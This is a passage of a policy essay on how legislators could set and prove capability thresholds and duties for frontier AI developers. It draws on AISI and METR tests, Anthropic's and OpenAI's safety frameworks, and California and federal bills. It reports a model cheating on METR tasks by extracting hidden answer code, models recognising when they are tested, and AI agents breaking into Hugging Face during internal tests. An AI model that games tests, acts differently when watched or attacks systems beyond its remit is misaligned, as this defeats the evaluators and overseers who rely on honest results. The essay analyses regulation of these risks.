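Legislators who put the burden of proof on the developer must also set the standard of proof. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A developer could meet that standard with 14 successes out of 100, since the model's true success rate is probably below 20 per cent. The duty applies in the table because the rule requires 95 per cent confidence. If legislators accepted a one-in-ten chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold, a developer with 14 successes would avoid the duty.

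All of this can go into a rule that a judge could apply by counting. For example, a duty might apply unless the model succeeds in 64 or fewer of 400 scenarios drawn at random by an outside body. Sixty-four is the highest score for which the whole confidence interval lies below 20 per cent. The rule would also have to make the developer report every run. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20 per cent has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. If its developer could take the test 20 times in private, with fresh scenarios each time, and report only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent.

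Some cases would remain unresolved however the legislature drafted the rule. For example, testers would need more than 6,000 scenarios to show with the same confidence that a model with a true rate of 19 per cent was below the threshold.

Real tests are often much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to complete. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The confidence intervals for the success rates are roughly 11 to 60 per cent and 31 to 83 per cent, which overlap too much for these attempts alone to establish that the later version was better. If the threshold were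 a 20 per cent success rate, the later result would be enough to show that the model had crossed it, but the earlier one would be inconclusive. All these attempts were on the same network, so even a thousand more would reveal little about how the model would do against a different one.

### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the selection of scenarios. If the testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, a larger sample only gives them a more precise estimate of a success rate that is too low. In the example, a team with better tools might have raised the success rate from 14 to 24 per cent. The test of 400 scenarios would then have produced a narrow interval well below the rate the model could achieve.

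AISI's own work has this limitation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI let each model use up to 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over time. AISI has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects recent models to do better with larger budgets. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing results from December 2026 as "a floor, not a ceiling".

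A developer that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to look for the most its model can do. A statute could require a minimum testing effort, such as a token budget, a set of tools and a number of hours from expert prompters, and judges could check compliance fairly easily. But attackers would not have to keep to the same budget, and as computing got cheaper, the required effort would fall behind what they could afford.

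Tests may also misrepresent the real danger. The December results came from Zero Energy, another simulated company network, which two OpenAI models took over without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations about the test. Nobody was defending the network, and an important Windows security feature was off. Unlike most organisations' networks, it was small and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended.

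A developer's lawyer could use every item on that list to argue that the test exaggerated the danger. The state's lawyer could reply that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and that it expected the models to do better with a human steering them. To choose between these arguments, a judge would need expert evidence on how success in the simulation relates to success outside it. More runs of the test would not provide that evidence.

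That evidence is thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and setting. Misuse is probably harder to anticipate in biology than in hacking, because a simulated network at least responds to an attack as software would, while a written plan for growing a pathogen may look sound to a panel of biologists and still fail in the lab.

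A test is also limited when models get nearly everything right. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that a model is above a 20 per cent threshold, but they don't show how far above. They are therefore little use for a second, higher threshold that brings stricter duties.

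METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has run into the same trouble with its software tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so estimates above that level are unstable. By November 2026, METR's researchers were describing abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. New tasks of 16 hours or more are slow to write and costly to run, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of development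 and the price of computing.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, sets out how much the scoring of these attempts mattered:

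| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

If a statute had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been far below it under METR's usual rule and far above it if cheating counted as success. Each approach has some merit, because cheating does not show that a model can do the task, but breaking into the scoring system shows an ability that should worry a regulator. Adding more tasks would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about the purpose of the test.

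METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so it must have relied on more than the time horizon. Under a statute like the one in *Ethyl*, an agency could defend such a conclusion by explaining its reasons. Defending it would be harder under a rule that made the time horizon decisive.

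According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so test results can overstate or understate how often the models would misbehave in real use.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic has tried to base a safety policy on capability thresholds for longer than most developers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version and said that it had found the old one's preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

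Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models had begun to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, since knowing the answers is not enough to make a weapon. The company therefore supported a long trial in a working laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

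If a year-long trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, officials can reasonably assume that its stronger successors do too. But if the trial finds no such help, officials learn little about the newer models, and few people still use the one tested. A law could avoid this problem by requiring a laboratory trial before every release, but that would delay each model for months. Without that requirement, officials would usually have to rely on the quick tests.

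Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by acting as though its models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it turned on the stricter safeguards, including automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In effect, the company took on the burden of proving that its models lacked the capability, and accepted the duty to apply the safeguards when it could not rule the capability out.

This worked tolerably well because the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic says that it could introduce them at reasonable cost, but that a single company might be unable to achieve the protections it had sketched for higher thresholds. According to a RAND report it cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". In a doubtful case, a burden of proof that makes a developer add some filters at one threshold could make it give up the whole product at the next. Legislators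 may therefore want to require less certainty before imposing a cheap duty than before imposing an expensive one.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that the ambiguity also weakened that case. Saying that it cannot rule out a danger may justify a company's own precautions, but it gives a sceptical legislator little reason to impose them on everyone else. A statute that puts the burden on every developer would not depend on a company persuading others to act, but its supporters would first have to persuade the legislature to pass it.

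Developers can sometimes tell that a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hacking ability has risen so fast that models went from possibly meeting the threshold to clearly meeting it within months. Biological ability may stay in doubt longer, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish but cannot let anyone complete a biological attack.

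### What a statistical certificate would cover

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators could avoid much of this ambiguity by borrowing from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that regulators certify systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A tester then samples the system's behaviour within those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

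Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies with slight alterations, such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, the tester records how strongly the network favoured its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can work out how often an alteration would make the network miss the pedestrian. The tester repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

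The method requires no access to the inside of the network, and another laboratory can repeat the test against the same limit. On networks small enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer, the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of that answer. However, the braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl list certifying a deployed system as future work.

Their own figures suggest how hard that would be. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion, and calculate the margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, under which

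samples needed = ln(1/α) ÷ (2 × margin²)

where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take over 70,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, but even a much more efficient one would need billions of images to support such a claim. The 20 per cent line for attack scenarios is far less demanding. To clear a model that scored 14 per cent, the same formula would require about 510 scenarios, which a regulator could afford.

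For language models, the statistical assumptions are a bigger problem than the calculations. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held, although the estimates happened to stay within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. The sample also has to be representative, because a narrow but catastrophic weakness may lie between the inputs the tester tried.

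Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks, which is their most important restriction for frontier AI law. An average over random alterations is a fair guide to the danger from glare, which falls on a camera more or less at random, but an attacker searches for an input that works. If one wording in a million defeats a model's safeguards, a tester who tries a few thousand at random will almost certainly miss it. Once an attacker finds that wording and posts it online, anyone can use it every time. The certificate would show that a system behaves consistently under ordinary disturbance, which is valuable in a car, but it would not show that a model cannot help someone build a weapon.

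The proposal's division of labour is still useful. Levy and Perl argue that the acceptable failure rate is a value judgement, which engineers cannot derive from data and developers should not make for themselves. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits. In the attack-scenario example, before anyone tested a model, an authority would publish the 20 per cent threshold, the pool from which testers draw scenarios, the minimum elicitation effort and the required level of confidence. A developer could then dispute whether its model had passed, but could not change the standard after seeing the score.

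A pass would apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates a system or its conditions of use change. Frontier developers update their models so often that some would need almost constant testing.

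## Choosing the kind of duty

A threshold determines when a developer's duties begin, but legislators also have to decide what those duties are. They can prescribe a precaution, set a limit on harm, demand reasonable care, make the developer write and follow its own plan, require it to disclose information, or forbid it to release a model without permission.

Suppose legislators want to stop thieves from copying a frontier model's weights. Each of these invented clauses pursues that aim differently:

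| Form of duty | Sample clause | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "No employee may copy model weights without a second employee's recorded approval." | Someone copied the weights and there is no record of approval |
| Outcome limit | "The chance that anyone steals the weights must stay below 1 per cent a year." | The chance was 1 per cent or more |
| General standard | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights." | A reasonable developer would have done more |
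| Plan the firm must write and follow | "A developer shall write, publish and follow a plan for protecting the weights." | The company has no plan, or departed from it |
| Duty to disclose | "A developer shall publish an accurate summary of how it protects the weights." | The summary is missing or false |
| Approval before release | "No developer may release a model until the agency has approved its security." | The company released the model without approval |

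The outcome limit is closest to what legislators want, but a court could rarely enforce it. A theft would not prove a breach, because a company that kept the yearly chance just under 1 per cent could still suffer one. If five developers did this, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would have its weights stolen within ten years. A careless company with a 10 per cent yearly chance would more often than not go five years without a theft. Outcome limits work better for things like factory smoke, which an inspector can measure.

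The fixed rule is much easier to enforce, but a company could follow it and still lose the weights to a hacker who got in without an employee's approval. A duty of reasonable care would also cover hacking, though both sides would need experts to testify about what a careful developer would have done. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers of systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to use reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

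Under the disclosure clause, a company could admit that its security was poor without breaking the law. The planning clause would bind the company to its own written plan, but that plan might require little. With prior approval, a court's job is easy because the agency has already made the hard decision about how much security is enough.

### When it pays to settle the content in advance

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials who write a rule do this before anyone acts, while a judge applying a standard such as "reasonable care" does it afterwards. A rule costs the government more to research, but it pays only once. Under a standard, each company pays for advice about what a court might decide, and courts work out the answer case by case until they have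 built up precedents.

A rule is therefore cheaper if it governs enough decisions:

decisions needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per decision

Suppose a rule on testing for biological risk costs $20 million more to write than a standard but saves $1.8 million in legal and expert fees each time a developer decides whether to release a model. The rule pays for itself after about 11 decisions. If five developers each release four models a year, that takes about seven months. But if new models make the test obsolete after six months, the rule will have applied to only ten decisions, and the standard would have been cheaper.

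A small number of developers and fast technical change therefore both favour standards. The rarity of a harm does not by itself favour them, because Kaplow's analysis depends on how often companies make the decision that the law governs, not how often a disaster follows. Developers control access to their weights every day, and basic precautions such as a second person's approval change slowly. Officials can sensibly write those precautions into a rule and use a standard to govern tests for abilities that nobody has seen before.

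The size of the possible harm is a reason to specify more of the duty in advance than this arithmetic suggests. A standard guides a company only as far as the company can predict what a court will decide. Drivers can look to many earlier accident cases, but a court might not decide what counts as reasonable care against an AI-assisted pandemic until after one had happened, when no company could pay for the damage. However, officials can also apply a standard before any harm occurs, as American drug regulators do when they decide whether a new medicine is safe and effective enough to sell.

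### When to rely on a company's own plan

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished requirements that apply when a firm plans, when it acts, and when its actions have results. Which of these a government should use depends, in their view, on whether officials can measure the results and whether one precaution would suit most firms:

| | Officials can measure the result | Officials cannot measure the result |
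|---|---|---|
| One precaution suits most firms | Prescribe the precaution or the result | Prescribe the precaution |
| Firms need different precautions | Prescribe the result | Make firms plan |

Food safety is one example. A cannery and an oyster packer face different hazards, and inspectors cannot test every fish for bacteria. American regulators therefore make seafood processors identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there and keep records of their checks.

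By these criteria, a government should rely heavily on plans to control catastrophic AI risk. Officials cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe. The leading developers resemble one another more than food-processing plants do, but nobody yet knows which precautions will reliably control the most capable models, so officials often have no single precaution to prescribe.

But the small number of developers weakens this argument. Food regulators depend on plans partly because they cannot study thousands of plants closely, whereas a government could assign specialists to each leading AI company. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a federal plan that OpenAI proposed, counts roughly five frontier labs. It suggests that at this scale government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a private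 industry that does not exist yet.

Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a firm may use its superior knowledge for its own ends, so officials need some way to tell a good plan from a poor one. A cannery that poisons people soon loses its customers, but an AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a pandemic while bearing the full cost of delaying a product. It could meet a duty to plan by writing down whatever it already intended to do.

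### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, combined nearly every form of duty. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model's risks and implement reasonable safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that the bill would also have prohibited releasing or using models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, and would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

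The central duty was a general standard. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. In August 2024 legislators changed this to "reasonable care", the familiar test in negligence law. They also listed factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. The protocol was therefore evidence of care, but following it did not guarantee that the developer would win in court.

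Shortly before the veto, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said in Myrow's radio report, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, that the bill made it very difficult or impossible for developers to know what they were supposed to do. In Kaplow's terms, he was objecting to the cost of predicting how a court would apply a standard, which would have been high with no earlier cases to consult. But ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, and gives them less guidance than SB 1047 did.

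A duty of care for AI companies has since come up again in Washington. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering one, along with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

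These objections are mostly about which models the bill covered and how much evidence supported it. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops most of the duties. Opposition from the industry probably explains this better than the veto message does. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's account and on the text of SB 53 in AGORA:

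| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training, then follow it | Large developers write, publish and follow one |
| Care | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No such duty |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the model | No such duty |
| Security of weights | Protect them before training begins | Describe security practices in the plan, and follow it |
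| Outside review | Annual audit | Describe in the plan how the company uses third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute; 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still mentions care, but only in its opening findings, and no clause makes it a duty. The findings say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

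The two bills would treat a weak plan very differently. Suppose a company plans to use a filter that blocks only the most obvious questions about pathogens, and it follows that plan and describes it honestly. The state could have argued under SB 1047 that a reasonable developer would have used a better filter, but the company has probably done nothing wrong under SB 53. If the company had instead promised an excellent filter and never switched it on, the state would have a much simpler case under SB 53, because it would only have to compare the promise with what the company did. But the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, whereas under SB 1047 a company that had spent $500 million on training compute could have owed up to $50 million for a first violation.

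The difficulty of proving risk is a weaker reason to drop the shutdown requirement, because inspectors can test a shutdown system by ordering a drill. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final bill required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, not weights that others had downloaded, which it could not switch off.

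Some of the abandoned duties may come back. In autumn 2026 Newsom recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown, subjecting each major AI company to ongoing independent evaluation, and requiring kill switches that a company's own models cannot compromise. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin strongly supports these proposals and notes that the incoming governor has pledged to pursue them. The legislature could take them up when it returns on 7 December.

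The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would impose a similar duty. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make covered companies keep the ability to stop their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved in the break-in.

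### Approval before release and the safety case

When a law requires approval before release, the developer bears the burden of proof. It has to persuade an official that the model is safe enough, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays off the market.

After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government began requiring offshore oil operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and explain how it controls those hazards, and it cannot operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

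For an AI model, a company might claim that release would not noticeably help a novice make a biological weapon. It could break this into smaller claims:

1. A novice would need help with at least one of several difficult steps.
2. The model gives no useful help with any of them in tests.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
4. Nobody could add the missing ability after release, for example by further training.

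A regulator can examine each claim separately and ask for more evidence on the weakest. The structure also shows how doubts accumulate. If the claims are independent and a reviewer is 90 per cent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes arguments a developer could make besides claiming that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer could argue that its safeguards would stop a dangerous model from causing harm, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. All three are harder to support than the claim that the model is too weak, but that claim is becoming unavailable as models improve. OpenAI could hardly make it for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company rates Critical for hacking.

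The main objection to prior approval is that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for the hardest risks. To show that safeguards will hold, a company has to anticipate attackers who will keep looking for ways round them. To show that a model will not evade human control, the company needs tests that the model does not recognise as tests, or a good understanding of the model's reasoning. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand.

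The objection seems right about loss of control, but supporters of prior approval can reply that a company should not release a model if it cannot explain why the model is safe. A legislature that agreed would impose a ban of unknown length, and it should vote on that openly. Otherwise officials would face strong pressure to accept weak safety cases, and companies could then advertise the approval as proof of safety. An agency could avoid some of these problems by first approving a model for a small group of users and requiring more evidence before wider release, much as drug regulators permit small trials before large ones.

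The burden of proof also depends on what happens when officials run out of time. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model before release. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An understaffed agency would thus allow models to be released without reaching a conclusion about them. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly warns that the approval requirement in OpenAI's plan would bind developers only to the extent that the government's testing centre could keep up with them.

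Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. To prevent such an attack, a law would have to govern how companies use models internally, so officials would have to review models earlier and more often.

### The three federal proposals

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in the form of duty they rely on:

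| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main form of duty | Who examines the developer | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill of July; revision announced in November | Follow the company's own plan; disclose | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order and must justify it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Obtain approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The regulator withholds approval |
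| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. They lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill, and the Associated Press describes him as resistant to anything that could hinder the industry.

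The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. The full revised text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December. The details below therefore come from the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

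Like California's SB 53, the July bill requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It goes further by directing a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Companies would keep much of their freedom to plan, but officials could raise the minimum as they learned which precautions worked.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill's general standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000 and fail if it were 1 in 100. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart. The standard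 also permits more danger from a more useful model.

In most cases a court would decide whether the company had hired a verifier, given it access to records and answered its findings within 14 days, and would not have to apply this test. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to do these things. It does not itself impose a fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected, although the regulations it calls for could require corrections. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for not fixing one testing method in law, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

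The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use to address an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Secretary would have to give written reasons and bear the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing. A company that defied the order could owe up to $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that covers any catastrophic risk that already exists, though a court would probably hesitate to read "imminent" so broadly.

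Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would place the burden on the developer by requiring approval before release. A developer that could not make an adequate safety case would have to delay release. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the legal difference is large, because the president's order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and, as MeriTalk notes, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

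The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, relies more on the government's own expertise. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, so the act could cover a model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim could then rely on what the model did, which is easier to prove than a risk, but only after the model has acted.

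The draft would also let officials require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs they use to develop them. A limit on inputs such as computing power could work as a fixed rule, because officials can check compliance against records of chip use. A limit on capability growth would be an outcome limit, and officials would have to measure abilities that testers already struggle to measure.

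The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write the safety standards before it could enforce them.

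## Letting developers write the thresholds that bind them

California made companies write their own standards, so it did not have to decide what a safe model looks like. Under section 22757.12 of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer decides in its framework what it will do when a model crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds, and must then "comply with" that framework.

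### How a company's plan becomes binding

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines its thresholds, what safeguards they trigger, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. The Act lists the subjects but leaves nearly all the content to the company. One developer could set its biological threshold at a model that can help a novice, and another at a model that can replace a team of specialists, and both would have described a threshold as the Act requires.

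The state only has to show that a company broke a promise in its framework, but the company can change those promises. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the Act sets no standard for a good one.

Suppose a framework requires an outside audit of any model that scores above 50 per cent on a biology test, and on 1 March a new model scores 55. The company raises the threshold to 60, releases the model the next day without an audit, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. That appears to meet the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. The state could argue that the old threshold still applied on the day of release, because a company must comply with the framework it has published. The Act does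 not settle the point. It requires a transparency report at release that summarises the company's risk assessments and their results, so an attentive reader might notice that the model scored 55.

A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might have a defence for saying that it complied and still owe a penalty for not complying.

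### What the European code adds

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets each company decide how much risk it will accept. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, in which a developer identifies risks, analyses them and then determines whether they are acceptable. But the code says much more than California's Act about what the company's criteria must contain:

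| Subject | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the thresholds | The company's choice | Measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, unless tiers do not suit the risk |
| Future models | No requirement | At least one tier that the model has not yet reached |
| Uncertainty | No requirement | The company must allow a safety margin |
| Unacceptable risk | The company does what its framework promises | The company must not go ahead |
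| Changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Record what changed and why; give the AI Office the new version within five business days |

A company could still comply with the code's format while setting a lenient tier. But the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could argue that a lenient tier fails that duty. California's Attorney General could not make the same argument under SB 53, which contains no such duty.

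The European requirements may nevertheless affect what California can enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both laws, has sections on risk acceptance, risk tiers and changes to the framework. If a company makes a promise in such a document to meet the European requirements, and does not limit it to Europe, California can try to enforce it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

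The first public dispute over SB 53's framework duty began within six weeks of the Act taking effect. It concerned OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to take several precautions, including having safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

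OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes a new coding model, the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

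OpenAI then introduced safeguards against misuse by customers, including automated monitors and identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier abilities. It had been monitoring its own internal use of coding models for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

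The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore California law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act requires so little (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

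OpenAI replied that it had never promised the safeguards for every High-rated model. It said it meant them to apply when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The system card already contained this explanation and an admission that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI conceded that readers could think the safeguards applied regardless of the model's autonomy, and said it would clarify its meaning in future versions.

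A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

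### How a court might read the clause

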